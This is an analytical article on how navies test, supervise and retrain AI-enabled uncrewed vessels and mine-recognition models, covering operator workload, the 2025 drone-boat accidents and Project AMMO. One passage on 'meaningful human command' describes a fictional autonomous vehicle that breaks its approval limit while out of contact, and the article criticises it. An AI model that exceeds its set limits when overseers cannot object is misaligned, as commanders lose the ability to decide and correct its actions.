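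This arrangement makes sense for rules that software can check exactly. No number of trials can prove that a drone will never break a rule, but engineers can analyse a short program that compares the drone's position with a boundary far more completely than they can analyse a neural network. The sidecar will still let the drone cross the boundary if the navigation system reports the wrong position, which is a real danger underwater. A rule against attacking civilian ships is much harder to enforce, because the sidecar would first have to recognise those ships, and for that it would need a model with the same weaknesses as the one it was guarding against.

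Fasano and Silva describe the sidecar as delegated human judgement, which is too generous for decisions about force because rules written before a mission cannot weigh civilian harm that nobody foresaw. They apply their framework only to a hypothetical drone and report no test results. A real trial would need to count the permitted actions that the sidecar blocked, because a drone could satisfy every prohibition by abandoning every mission.

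### Certifying the crew and the machine together

Britain's armed forces certify equipment and people separately. One authority confirms that a machine is "safe to operate", and another trains people to "operate safely". *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues from Cranfield University and the Royal Navy, compares this to the roadworthiness test for a car and the licence for its driver.

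Spayne and colleagues argue that the division between equipment and training authorities stops working when an AI makes decisions that a person used to make. Because the AI's behaviour depends on its training data, equipment authorities cannot assess it with their usual software certification. Training authorities know how to teach people, but not how to validate data. Spayne and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary ship whose AI seals a burning compartment and kills the engineers inside to save the vessel. The valves and gas system work as intended, so the important question is whether the AI's judgement was acceptable.

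The researchers propose a third certificate, "safe to operate itself safely", which would cover the model and its data throughout its life. The existing two would remain, since the system still contains ordinary hardware and people may have to intervene. Some systems would never qualify. They were still checking the proposal through interviews when they wrote the paper, so they had no evidence that it improved safety.

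Their interviews revealed a practical reason to test manual takeover. Some developers of autonomous ships and cars had left out manual controls because they assumed nobody would need them, then had to add them or abandon trials.

A third certificate would fill a gap for highly autonomous vessels, but a recognition model with a human supervisor also needs a joint certificate. The model, the console and the sailor could each pass separately, yet the sailor might still accept most of the model's errors. The joint certificate would cover a particular version of the model, its alert threshold, the crew's training and the waters in which the model and crew had passed a test together. A change to any of these would prompt a check of whether the certificate still applied.

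### American rules and a smaller test office

The Pentagon's manual comes close to this in several ways. It requires testers to evaluate the human-machine team as well as the model, examine the effect of compressing a model for new hardware, and use simulation for rare and dangerous conditions. Programme managers must say in advance which changes in service will trigger more testing. However, the manual sets no minimum number of trials, so a programme could satisfy it with a test too small to reveal a serious problem.

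The December 2024 version of the manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until test methods mature. It therefore fits a sonar classifier much better than Maven's use of a language model to rank targets.

The armed services run their own operational tests, and the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reviews the plans and results of programmes on its oversight list. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cites a review that found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of the best systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reported a reduction from about 94 staff to 46 and the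 loss of most of the office's 100 to 200 contractors, for an expected saving of $300 million a year. Robert Behler, who led the office during Donald Trump's first term, said it would not be able to meet its obligations to Congress, according to CBS News.

A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that civilian posts for naval warfare had fallen from 15 to six and then recovered to eight. The oversight list had shrunk from 265 programmes to 173, but the average load across the whole office still rose from about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts to nearly four in January 2026. Staff told GAO that they had been given programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons with undocumented shortcomings were now more likely to reach crews.

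Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, as Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes, so the shorter list is not in itself proof of neglect. But the loss of expertise is a particular problem for AI, because someone has to notice when 60 trials came from only six crews, or when the test operators had helped to design the display.

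### Sea trials and the case for fielding early

A fleet experiment lets sailors try equipment in different ways to learn how to use it, whereas a test has fixed conditions and a pass mark. The US Navy has done both with uncrewed vessels. In 2023, the vessel *Ranger* crossed the Pacific during the experiment Integrated Battle Problem 23.2. In 2026, seven companies took medium-sized vessels to sea to compete for orders (MarineLink, *Seven Firms Advance in US Navy’s Medium USV Program*, 2026).

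The Navy assessed whether each vessel could perceive its surroundings, follow the international rules for avoiding collisions and complete a long mission, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms*. The mission required vessels to travel more than 360 nautical miles over roughly 26 hours with a single input from a control station, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*. One company, Birdon, did not meet the requirements. In September, the Navy ordered ten vessels from each of three others at an average of $40 million per vessel, according to Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026).

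A 26-hour run is an achievement for an uncrewed vessel but provides little evidence of reliability. If failures occur at a constant rate, one run without a failure is consistent with a rate as high as 3 ÷ 26 per hour, or about one failure every nine hours. Ruling out a rate above one failure a month would take about 90 days without a failure. The vessels presumably spent other time at sea. The long mission also tested supervision very little, since it was a success if the operator had nothing to do. A better test of the team would have included a confusing fishing fleet, a failed radar and an operator watching several vessels.

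Harper (2026), in *Navy to procure 30 robotic ships at an average cost of $40M*, reports that the Navy set up a centre to develop tactics and training for uncrewed systems less than a week before it announced the order for 30 vessels. The first are due by the end of September 2027, so the centre has about a year to work out how crews should supervise them. If it finds that operators need a different display or control, the Navy will already have agreed to buy all 30.

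Supporters of early fielding would reply that the Navy will learn what operators need only by giving them vessels. In *Prototype Warfare* (*The Maritime Executive*, 2026), Josh Richards argues that a long voyage shows that a vessel's engineering works, while repeated work alongside destroyers and supply ships shows how commanders can use it when communications deteriorate. Sailors can also discover that the Navy asked for the wrong thing. *Prototype Warfare in the Maritime Domain*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes a similar case to the Royal Navy, on the grounds that sensors and software can change much faster than ships.

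Navies can put systems into use early and still test them thoroughly. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the US armed services involve testers from the start, test repeatedly as designs change and keep collecting users' views. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, suggests adapting safety rules for tests of uncrewed systems, because a failure puts fewer of the testers' own people at risk. That is reasonable on an empty range but not in a strait full of ferries, where a failure could endanger passengers.

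The case against giving crews prototypes is strongest when a navy uses the label "prototype" to avoid testing a system. Crews may form habits around a version that engineers soon replace, and the navy may end up with several incompatible systems that each need their own training. RUSI acknowledges the risk of building a fleet of experimental systems that cannot grow into a usable force. A navy that has already spent money on a design may also find it harder to admit that the design has failed.

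How early a navy fields a system should depend on whether the crew can correct its mistakes. A navy can learn a great deal by giving an unfinished mine-search model to a few crews, provided they search the same seabed again by established methods before any ship relies on the result. An attack on the wrong ship can't be undone, so a system that recommends or carries out attacks needs to pass its tests with ordinary crews before it is fielded.

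## Operators supervising systems at sea

Once an uncrewed vessel leaves harbour, its operator can control it only through a radio or satellite link, which may fail. Commanders therefore have to decide some things before launch, including what the vessel should do if the link fails.

### One mission from planning to recovery

In this invented example, a navy sends an armed uncrewed boat to spend 12 hours looking for minelaying craft near a strait. The table shows who can decide what at each stage. Some of the controls exist. Leidos, which makes the US Navy's *Seahawk*, says the vessel can follow commanded waypoints and steer around restricted areas (ExecutiveBiz, *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities*, 2026).

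| | Before launch | During the mission | After contact is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Commander sets a box of 10 by 10 nautical miles and closes the ferry lane | Operator can move the boat or shrink the box | Boat keeps to the last box it received |
| Targets | Commander allows attacks only on craft laying mines, each with approval | Operator identifies each craft and approves or refuses an attack | Nobody can approve an attack or correct an identification |
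| Time | Commander sets orders to expire after 12 hours | Commander can shorten or extend them | Orders expire on schedule |
| Stopping | Commander lists conditions for going home, such as a failed radar or ten minutes without contact | Operator can call off an attack or take the helm | Only the listed conditions can stop the boat |

During the mission, the operator can intervene at three levels, which *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) calls strategic, tactical and direct control. An operator might send a group of boats to another area, tell one boat to stay farther from a fishing fleet, or steer that boat by hand.

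Limits on area and time matter most when the link fails. Without the box, a boat travelling at 10 knots could be anywhere in a circle of 314 square nautical miles after an hour without contact. The box confines it to 100 square nautical miles. The commander's information about traffic also goes out of date. A merchant ship moving at 15 knots could be seven miles outside the box at the last contact and inside it half an hour later.

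The worst moment for an operator to lose contact with a drone is just after approving an attack. If the operator then learns that the supposed minelayer is a fishing boat, they cannot call off the attack. Designers could make each approval lapse unless the operator's console renews it every few seconds. A broken link would then cancel the attack, but only if the drone had not yet fired.

Before anyone tows the boat for recovery, the operator should make its weapon safe, put the engine in neutral and switch off autonomous mode. The towing crew should be able to see that all three steps are done, because they are in danger if one is missed.

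### How many vessels one person can supervise

A rough estimate of an operator's workload is

minutes of work per hour = vessels × interventions per hour × minutes per intervention

An operator supervising six vessels that each need two three-minute interventions an hour is busy for 36 minutes of every hour. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) discusses a "six-ships concept" for merchant shipping in which one operator gives each of six vessels about ten minutes an hour. That fills the hour and leaves no time for an emergency.

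Even 36 minutes is less comfortable than it looks, because vessels can need help at the same time. Each vessel in the example needs attention 10% of the time. If their needs are independent, the chance that at least one of the other five already needs attention when a vessel calls is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

With three vessels it is 19%. The real figures are higher, because a waiting vessel still needs attention. One jammer, squall or fishing fleet can also affect every vessel at the same time. If all six need attention at once, the operator reaches the last one after 15 minutes.

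An operator who has to steer one boat by hand can't supervise the others. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control for automated road vehicles, repeats a question from earlier research about how many extra operators a group needs when an operator must take over one vehicle. It could need as many as one for each remaining vehicle. A navy should therefore plan for the busiest hour it expects, or make sure the other boats can safely wait.

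In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested 32 navigators and video-game players in a simulator. The participants supervised one or three vessels, with or without a decision-support system. They watched passively for five or 30 minutes, then had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. In the first event, the automation detected the problem and handed over control, while in the second, the participants had to notice it and take over themselves.

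People did worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, when they had less time, and when they had no decision support. The longer wait bored them but affected their performance only slightly. Neither navigators nor gamers did better than the other group.

The experiment is good evidence that supervising extra vessels makes operators perform worse, but it does not establish a safe maximum. Five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, so each comparison was probably between two groups of 16, which is too few to show that gamers can replace navigators. Half an hour of monitoring is also weak evidence of how operators would perform at the end of a night watch.

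### Why taking control takes time

Experiments with highly automated inland vessels suggest that operators need more than 20 seconds to take control even in simple scenarios, according to *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025). *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover Preliminary Results* points out that such estimates assume the operator is already in the control room. Surveys about conventional merchant ships suggest that taking control requires several minutes, including the walk to the controls. At 20 knots, a vessel travels about 200 metres in 20 seconds and one nautical mile in three minutes.

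Operators supervising systems at sea spend much of their time working out what is happening. Lynch (2025) notes in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that remote operators lack the physical cues they would have on board and depend more on the technology. Somebody on a bridge may feel the hull slam or hear an engine change note, but an operator ashore will notice these things only if a sensor measures them and the display shows them. Zhang and colleagues found that operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

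An operator can also take control of a vessel without knowing which mode it is in, or assume that a colleague has control. In a sound handover procedure, the new operator would state the vessel's mode, course and nearest danger before the previous operator gives up control. This is practical at a change of watch but takes too long if a collision is 20 seconds away.

The vessel therefore needs something safe to do while it waits. *Foundation models on the bridge* tests software that recognises hazards from camera images and chooses a safety manoeuvre. One aim is to let a single operator supervise several vessels, although the tests involved only one vessel. The simplest manoeuvre is to stop, but a stopped boat can become a hazard, as the US Navy found in 2025.

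### The 2025 drone-boat accidents

In August 2025, Reuters reported on two accidents in US Navy tests off California. In June, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. In July, a drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit its side and vaulted over the deck. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The Navy and the two boatbuilders declined to comment.

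The Navy had earlier attributed the June accident to an "inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. Safety investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomous mode, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). In that mode, the boat had to keep 80 metres from every other object, and it sped away while still tied to the towboat. It later turned and advanced on the towboat for reasons that remain unclear.

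The table separates the causes of these accidents and two other failures that year.

| Failure | Software or equipment | People |
|---|---|---|
| May: about 30 boats idled | Boats rejected their inputs | Sailors said company representatives had misguided the military |
| June: capsizing | One remote message could unlock autonomous mode, and the software apparently made no allowance for a tow line | Operator sent the message by mistake |
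| July: collision | A software glitch accompanied the stall, and the second boat did not avoid the first | A source alleged human error but gave no public details |
| August: boats adrift | Starlink's satellite network failed | Planners had relied heavily on one network |

Operator error started the June accident, but better training alone would have been a poor remedy. Engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. The towboat's captain, who was best placed to see the danger, had no way to control the drone. The episode lasted three minutes, and some operators might need about that long to take over a merchant ship.

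The cause of the July collision is harder to determine. The second boat's collision avoidance may have failed or been off, or a person may have been steering. Each possibility would need a different fix, and the public accounts do not establish which one occurred.

The main source for the May failure is a Wall Street Journal report, which Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* repeats. Crews spent the night towing the boats to shore, and the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Idling is a reasonable response for one boat in open water, but 30 idle boats can endanger everyone else in an exercise.

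*Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (Marine Link, 2026) reports that a Starlink outage in August left two dozen boats out of contact for almost an hour. A Navy report on tests that April had already found that the network struggled when operators controlled many vehicles at once. The network can therefore limit how many boats one person supervises before workload does. Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute think tank, argued that the network's benefits outweigh the risk of an outage. That is a fair argument for using Starlink, though an outage is much less serious if the boats also have a second link that does not fail with the first.

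The boats have since done better. At an exercise in 2026, the Navy used the same type to strike a retired warship, according to Sandboxx's *navy used reconnaissance sea drones to sink 820 foot warship* (2026). The strike is evidence that the boats can carry out a planned attack, but no operator had to decide whether the target was an enemy.

### If the controlling ship is lost

In October 2026, acting US Navy Secretary Hung Cao announced that a large uncrewed surface vessel had deployed with the carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt, the first such vessel to sail with a carrier strike group. Bloomberg's *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) identifies it as *Seahawk*. The vessel was unarmed when Leidos delivered it to the Navy in 2021, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. The Navy has not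 disclosed what *Seahawk* now carries, but Cao invited the audience to imagine "having more guns out there". Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* (2026) asks what happens to such vessels if the ship controlling them is lost.

Unlike a crewed warship, where the next officer takes over if the captain dies, an uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to take command. Leidos says that *Seahawk* can stay under control through alternate communications paths if its main link fails, but those paths are useful only if somebody is at the other end. Another ship taking over control would need the right equipment and codes, a qualified operator, the vessel's current orders and the authority to change them.

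Before sailing, a commander could name a second ship to take over supervising the vessel if the first is hit, and a third in case both are. The vessel would accept a new ship only after checking its codes, since an enemy might impersonate it. The vessel would also need a rule for cases where the first ship has only lost its radio, because otherwise two ships could give it conflicting orders.

The operator on the ship that takes over also needs spare time. If two ships each supervise six boats with the workload in the earlier example, and one ship sinks, the other ship's operator would have 12 boats and 72 minutes of work an hour. Some boats would have to go home or wait.

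Permission to fire is the hardest part of control to pass on. If it lapses when the controlling ship is lost, an enemy can disarm several vessels by sinking one. If it continues, the vessels may attack on the lost ship's orders with nobody supervising them. It is safer for permission to lapse until a successor confirms it. A commander might make a narrow exception for shooting down incoming missiles, where waiting could lead to the loss of another ship.

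*Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force* (Fabey, 2026) reports Clark's view, based on wargames, that teaming crewed and uncrewed forces wastes the advantages of both, and that the Navy should rely more on formations of uncrewed systems alone. Such a formation would not lose its operators if a nearby destroyer sank. But it would still need a commander somewhere, probably over a longer communications link, so it would depend even more on orders given in advance.

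### Control during a mission or command before it

Supporters of meaningful human control want a person to be able to intervene while the system is operating. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists four requirements that definitions of the term tend to share: a trained operator with clear information, the means and time to intervene, a predictable and well-tested system, and accountability throughout the system's life. None of these requires the operator to steer every boat.

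The best argument for control is that facts change after a commander gives an order. Suppose the boat near the strait finds a craft that has been laying mines. Before the boat can attack, the craft surrenders, or stops to pick up survivors from a sinking ferry. The order to attack minelayers was sound when the commander gave it, but carrying it out now would be wrong. A person who sees the survivors can call off the attack even if nobody thought to write a rule about them.

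Hepworth and colleagues prefer "meaningful human command". They base it on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and trusts subordinates to decide how to carry it out. They argue that an enemy will attack the communications link, so a system that needs continuous control will fail when a navy most needs it. Waiting for a person also gives up much of the speed that makes autonomy useful. In their view, responsibility stays with the chain of people who decided to deploy the system.

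The limits on supervision strengthen their case. An operator supervising six boats with 20 seconds to act may have only nominal control. The commander who planned the mission the day before had time to study the traffic, consult a lawyer and close the ferry lane.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed and to ask before any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's request doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without approval, which the commander gives once contact returns.

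They treat this as disciplined initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is. But the vehicle broke its limit precisely when the commander could not object, and approving an action afterwards is not the same as deciding on it. An armed boat operating on the same principle might leave its assigned area to pursue a minelayer into the ferry lane. Orders therefore need to distinguish preferences, which a machine may weigh against the purpose of the mission, from prohibitions, which it may never break. An earlier version of the idea, which Hepworth and colleagues trace to Devitt, comes closer to making this distinction. It confines a system to specified actions in specified situations through directives written in advance, like those patients leave for their doctors.

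Some decisions can be made before a mission and others during it. A ban on entering the ferry lane can be set beforehand and works without a link, because the lane doesn't move. Permission to attack a ship depends on what the ship is doing at the time, so a person should give it during the mission, and the boat should hold fire if it loses contact. This is a military disadvantage, because an enemy can prevent an attack by jamming the link. Defence against missiles may justify standing permission, because a missile has no one aboard who could surrender and there is little time to ask. Even then the limits have to be narrow, since a crew can mistake friendly jets for missiles, as the crew of USS Gettysburg did.

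### Varying supervision with reliability

The amount of supervision can vary. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* (Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff) proposes software for army targeting that determines which steps a person must check, based on the AI's confidence at each step and how much risk the commander will accept. A detection skips the first human check if confidence is high enough, and otherwise waits for an analyst. A person always makes the final decision to fire.

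The proposal addresses a real bottleneck, because AI could find thousands of possible targets faster than analysts can inspect them. A navy could use the same approach to give its operators more time for doubtful contacts. The weakness is that a model's confidence scores do not measure how often it is right. Suppose 800 of 1,000 detections score highly enough to skip the first check. If 2% of those are wrong, 16 errors reach the person who authorises attacks. In unfamiliar waters, the error rate might rise to 10% while the scores stay high, and 80 errors would then reach that person without triggering any extra checks.

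A commander under attack may accept more risk and remove checks to act faster, just when smoke, jamming or unfamiliar decoys make the AI less accurate.

Recent results from the same waters would be a better basis for reducing supervision. Lowrance and colleagues already want analysts to spot-check sensor images for targets the AI missed. Analysts could also check a random sample of the detections that skipped inspection. In a sample of 100, they would find about two errors at the old rate and ten at the new one. That difference is usually enough to reveal the change and trigger a return to full checks. Analysts cannot do this for a boat that is out of contact, so a boat that loses its link should never be allowed to attack a wider range of targets.

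## Operators in retraining and revising deployed models

When a model becomes less accurate in new waters, operators can limit the harm by checking more of its answers, but to improve the model, engineers have to retrain it with new labelled data, some of which comes from operators. The US Navy's main attempt to speed this up is Project AMMO, its programme for updating mine-recognition models. The Navy began it in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. Both were worried that the models were inaccurate and slow to adapt, according to Verdict (2024). The Navy, DIU and their suppliers have since published plenty about how fast models can be updated, but very little about how accurate they are.

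### From one mission to the next version

Taylor (2024), in *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*, recounts an example of the old process from Doug Beck, then DIU's director. Operators of Lionfish, an underwater drone, had to remove the software from the vehicle and mail it to engineers, who sent it back six months later.

AMMO uses tools from five software companies to connect the steps in updating a deployed model, while other contractors build the recognition models. DIU's *Arize Ai*, a catalogue page about one of the five companies, lists the steps: monitoring the model in service, getting data off the vehicle, retraining the model, adapting it to the vehicle's computer, validating it and redeploying it.

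Operators contribute from the start by choosing where the drone searches, recovering it and reviewing the contacts it reports. Their decisions can serve as the first labels for the new data, and they can add facts that the sonar doesn't record, such as a diver's discovery that a supposed mine was an oil drum.

Sending data ashore from a ship can be slow. Over a link of two megabits a second, the 500 gigabytes recorded on a mission would take about 23 days to send, while 2,000 selected pictures of one megabyte each would take just over two hours. A person or software therefore has to choose which pictures to send, and the rest can't be used to improve the model until the ship reaches port.

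Engineers ashore then look for errors. A recognition model turns each picture into a long list of numbers. Fiddler AI, another of the five companies, makes software that plots these lists so that similar pictures appear close together. If many new pictures fall in an area with no training pictures, the drone has probably met something unfamiliar. But the plot doesn't show whether the model's answers are wrong. Unfamiliar sand may cause no errors, while a half-buried mine can appear among familiar rocks. Operators' reports of actual mistakes are therefore valuable. Fiddler AI also makes software that explains a model's answers. The company described this software as helping developers and, "in the future", operators, though Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* already counts operators among those it has helped.

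Experts relabel the selected pictures, and engineers retrain the model and test it on old and new examples. The new version then needs approval, ideally from someone who did not train it and has heard from operators who tried it. In a 2024 Bloomberg story carried by gCaptain, DIU officials said the Navy can send the approved version to a drone when it surfaces, without lifting the drone out of the water.

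The Navy tried the full retraining cycle at an exercise in autumn 2023. The team collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned them to the operators, according to Commander Eli Ford, a Navy programme manager quoted by ExecutiveBiz.

### How much faster, and by whose count

The public figures come from DIU and two of the software companies, Domino Data Lab (2024) and Latent AI. Domino repeated its claim to Reuters in 2026 (Stone, 2026, *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*).

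| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Searching the seabed takes half the time, with ten fewer sailors and missions two days shorter | DIU official, 2024 |
| Deploying a model takes less than a week instead of six months | DIU official, 2024 |
| Updating models took 97% less time at the 2023 exercise | DIU, 2024 |
| Deploying takes two weeks instead of six months, and retraining two weeks instead of 12 months | Domino, 2024 |
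| Updates are 18 times faster | Latent AI |
| Updates take days instead of up to six months | Domino, 2026 |

A 97% cut would reduce six months to five or six days, while an 18-fold improvement would reduce it to about ten days. The companies and DIU were probably timing different steps. Even by Domino's slower 2024 count, retraining and then deploying a model would take four weeks instead of 18 months.

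Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, told Reuters that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week rather than a year. That is plausible if the Navy already has labelled pictures of Iranian mines, or good simulations of them. If it has to find some mines first, collecting the pictures may take much longer than retraining the model, which would make fast retraining less useful in a war.

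DIU's Navy lead, Alex Campbell, credited the savings in sailors and mission time to the AI tools in general, so they are not evidence that faster updates save labour. Bloomberg's story also doesn't give the original size of the team, so ten sailors could be a small part of it or most of it.

The Navy has nevertheless spent more and more on the project. DIU's contracts with the five companies had a ceiling of $7.5 million. In April 2025 Domino won a further $16.5 million, and the work began to expand beyond mines, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). The April 2026 contract, worth up to $99.7 million, pays for software that combines data from several types of sensor, monitors how well models perform in the field and sends out corrections. The growing sums suggest that the Navy, which can see test results that outsiders can't, is satisfied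 with the tools.

### Whether the updated models detect more mines

A navy can update a model quickly without improving it. The best public evidence that AMMO improved detection is a statement by Shaun Lieb, a Navy task force commander, that it had made the Navy better at finding targets in a complex undersea environment, but he gave no numbers. Domino's 2024 announcement, Fiddler AI's case study and Stone's report contain no detection rate or false-alarm rate either. Fiddler AI mentions government acceptance tests, but these checked whether its software worked, was secure and could install itself automatically, not whether a model recognised mines.

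DIU published accuracy standards for the mine-clearing contest it announced in May (DIU, 2026), but the standards applied to contestants' equipment. Another supplier, Striveworks (2026), announced that its AI had kept its accuracy on several Navy vessels as conditions at sea changed. Stable accuracy is useful, but it does not show that the accuracy was high.

The Navy has a good reason to keep its models' performance figures secret, since an enemy would like to know which mines the models miss. The lack of published figures is therefore not evidence that the models are bad. To show an improvement, the Navy would need to run the old and new versions on the same pictures from a new site, with labels from experts who had seen neither version's output. It could then publish the difference between the two scores without revealing either one.

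The benefit of speed depends heavily on that difference. For example, a hypothetical model that finds 60% of mines on an unfamiliar seabed, where drones pass over ten mines a week, would miss 104 over the 26 weeks of the old update cycle. If engineers raised its detection rate to 90% after one week, it would miss 29. If they raised it only to 65%, it would miss about 92, so the quick update would prevent about 12 misses instead of 75.

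### How feedback can make a model worse

Operators' decisions provide training labels with little extra work, but errors in those labels matter most in the rarest class. Suppose operators review 1,000 alerts, 100 of which are mines. They recognise 90 of the mines and mistake 20 of the 900 harmless objects for mines. They are right 97% of the time, but 20 of their 110 "mine" labels, or 18%, are wrong. Divers could check all 110 of those objects, but to find the ten missed mines they would have to search the 890 objects labelled harmless.

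Over-trust makes the problem worse. If the model classifies a half-buried mine as a rock and the operator agrees without looking closely, the agreement can enter the training data as a label. The next version may classify such mines as rocks with even higher confidence. To prevent this, the experts who label pictures independently must not see the model's or the operator's classification.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated how a person and an AI program learn from each other while planning an imaginary cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city. Their formula for the program's learning is

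change in AI competence = a × human feedback − b × volatility of the environment

where a and b set how strongly each factor counts. In the simulation, both partners improved for the first half hour, but then trust collapsed faster than the oversight rules could gradually reduce the program's authority. Maathuis and Cools chose the numbers themselves, so the result illustrates a possible problem without showing how likely it is. The formula may also be too kind to bad feedback. It treats poor feedback as a smaller gain, whereas wrong labels can make a real model worse than it was before.

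Contacts that nobody checks never get labeled. If the model flags 80 of 100 mines and operators check only the alerts, the other 20 mines will be missing from the new data. A test built from those data would show the old model detecting 80 out of 80 mines. Checking a random sample of unflagged contacts could reveal some of the missed mines, but mines are so rare that a useful sample would be large and expensive to check. With 20 mines among 9,000 unflagged contacts, a sample of 500 would contain about one mine on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none. The navy would probably learn more about what the model misses by laying dummy mines or searching a small area again with a different sonar.

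Retraining can also damage older skills, because it alters parameters the model uses to recognise familiar mines. Say a model finds 180 of 200 test mines on sand and 50 of 100 on rock. After engineers retrain it on pictures of rock, it finds 160 on sand and 80 on rock. Its overall detection rate has risen from 77% to 80%, but a crew that returns to sand will miss twice as many mines as before. Engineers can reduce the damage by mixing old pictures into the new training data, and can detect it by scoring the model separately on each seabed and type of mine.

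### Releasing a new version safely

Engineers need a fixed test set to compare versions, because otherwise a higher score may only mean that the test was easier. They can add a second set for new threats and keep the first unchanged. As with the original model, testers should keep some pictures hidden from the developers.

Even a well-kept test set may be too small to compare two versions of a model. If the new version finds 12 mines that the old one missed but misses 18 that the old one found, that is only weak evidence that it is worse, because two equally good versions that disagreed on 30 mines would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time. A navy may therefore be able to retrain a model in days but have too few pictures of mines to learn whether the new version is better.

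More frequent updates also give crews more versions to learn. If operators need an 80-minute practice session for each version, two versions a year take less than three hours, but weekly versions take 69 hours a year. Skipping the sessions would leave crews supervising a model that behaves differently from the one they trained on. A sensible compromise would be to release urgent fixes, such as one for a new enemy mine, immediately and save the rest for a quarterly version that crews practise with first. Each version should come with a short note on what operators can expect, such as fewer false alarms on gravel but more in weed, and an unchanged alert threshold.

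Engineers should keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails, and an operator who notices a sudden run of strange answers should be able to request a rollback to it. However, a drone that is out of contact can't receive the old version until it surfaces, and a rollback doesn't correct decisions that crews have already made. If engineers learn after nine days that a new version misses one type of mine, ships may already be using lanes that drones searched with it. Crews therefore need a record of which version the drones used on each strip of seabed, so that they know where to search again. AMMO's workflow, as Chen presented it, already tracks each model's lineage, and the Navy could extend this record to include the areas searched with each version.

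### A strategy that measures speed

In June 2026 the Department of the Navy released a data and AI strategy that applies a similar loop to the whole service. It calls the loop the Bits2Effects Cycle. Barrett describes five stages:

1. Sensors, weapons and vessels capture data automatically instead of discarding it.
2. The Navy moves the data to where it can process them, including from ships with poor communications.
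3. Increasingly automated tools mark the data's security classification and control who may use them.
4. Trained staff use AI tools and computing power to turn the data into new capabilities.
5. The Navy tests these and puts them into use, then feeds the results and lessons back into the cycle.

Each stage depends on the one before, so the Navy can use the cycle to find where updates are delayed, as MeriTalk explains. For AMMO, the cause might be the slow link from the ship or a shortage of people to label pictures. A new team is to choose priority cycles and start reporting on their performance by the end of December 2026. By the end of March 2027, the Navy also wants to show that it can send operational data from the field to its central systems.

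The strategy measures how quickly the Navy adapts. In its foreword, acting Secretary Hung Cao calls speed "the decisive variable", in keeping with the Pentagon's wider policy. Speed is worth measuring, because a crew that waits six months for a correction may spend much of that time with a model that everyone knows is faulty. But if speed is the only measure, a harmful update that arrives quickly counts as a success.

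It also rewards a team for cutting tests, which belong to the same stage as putting a system into use. If an update takes six days and two of them go on retesting, the team could improve its time by a third by skipping the tests. Compared with the old six months, those two days make almost no difference to the crew. The Navy could remove the temptation by reporting a few other figures next to the time:

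- the change in detection and false-alarm rates on a fixed test set
- the share of updates that it had to withdraw
- the share of operators who had practised with a version before using it

### Destroyers that collect their own training data

The Navy is extending the loop to crewed warships. On 22 October 2026 the software company Applied Intuition announced a contract to install its Intelligent Perception System on five destroyers. The Vanguard USA's *Navy fields Applied Intuition AI on 5 Burke destroyers* quotes the company's release and cites Breaking Defense for the contract's $25 million value.

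Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) describes a system that uses cameras and infrared sensors to detect, track and classify nearby vessels. Sailors on the bridge see its labels laid over the picture and receive an alert if a vessel is on a dangerous course. The combat information centre also receives the classifications and predicted movements. The ship keeps recording, sends useful clips ashore when bandwidth and security allow, and can receive a retrained model without returning to port.

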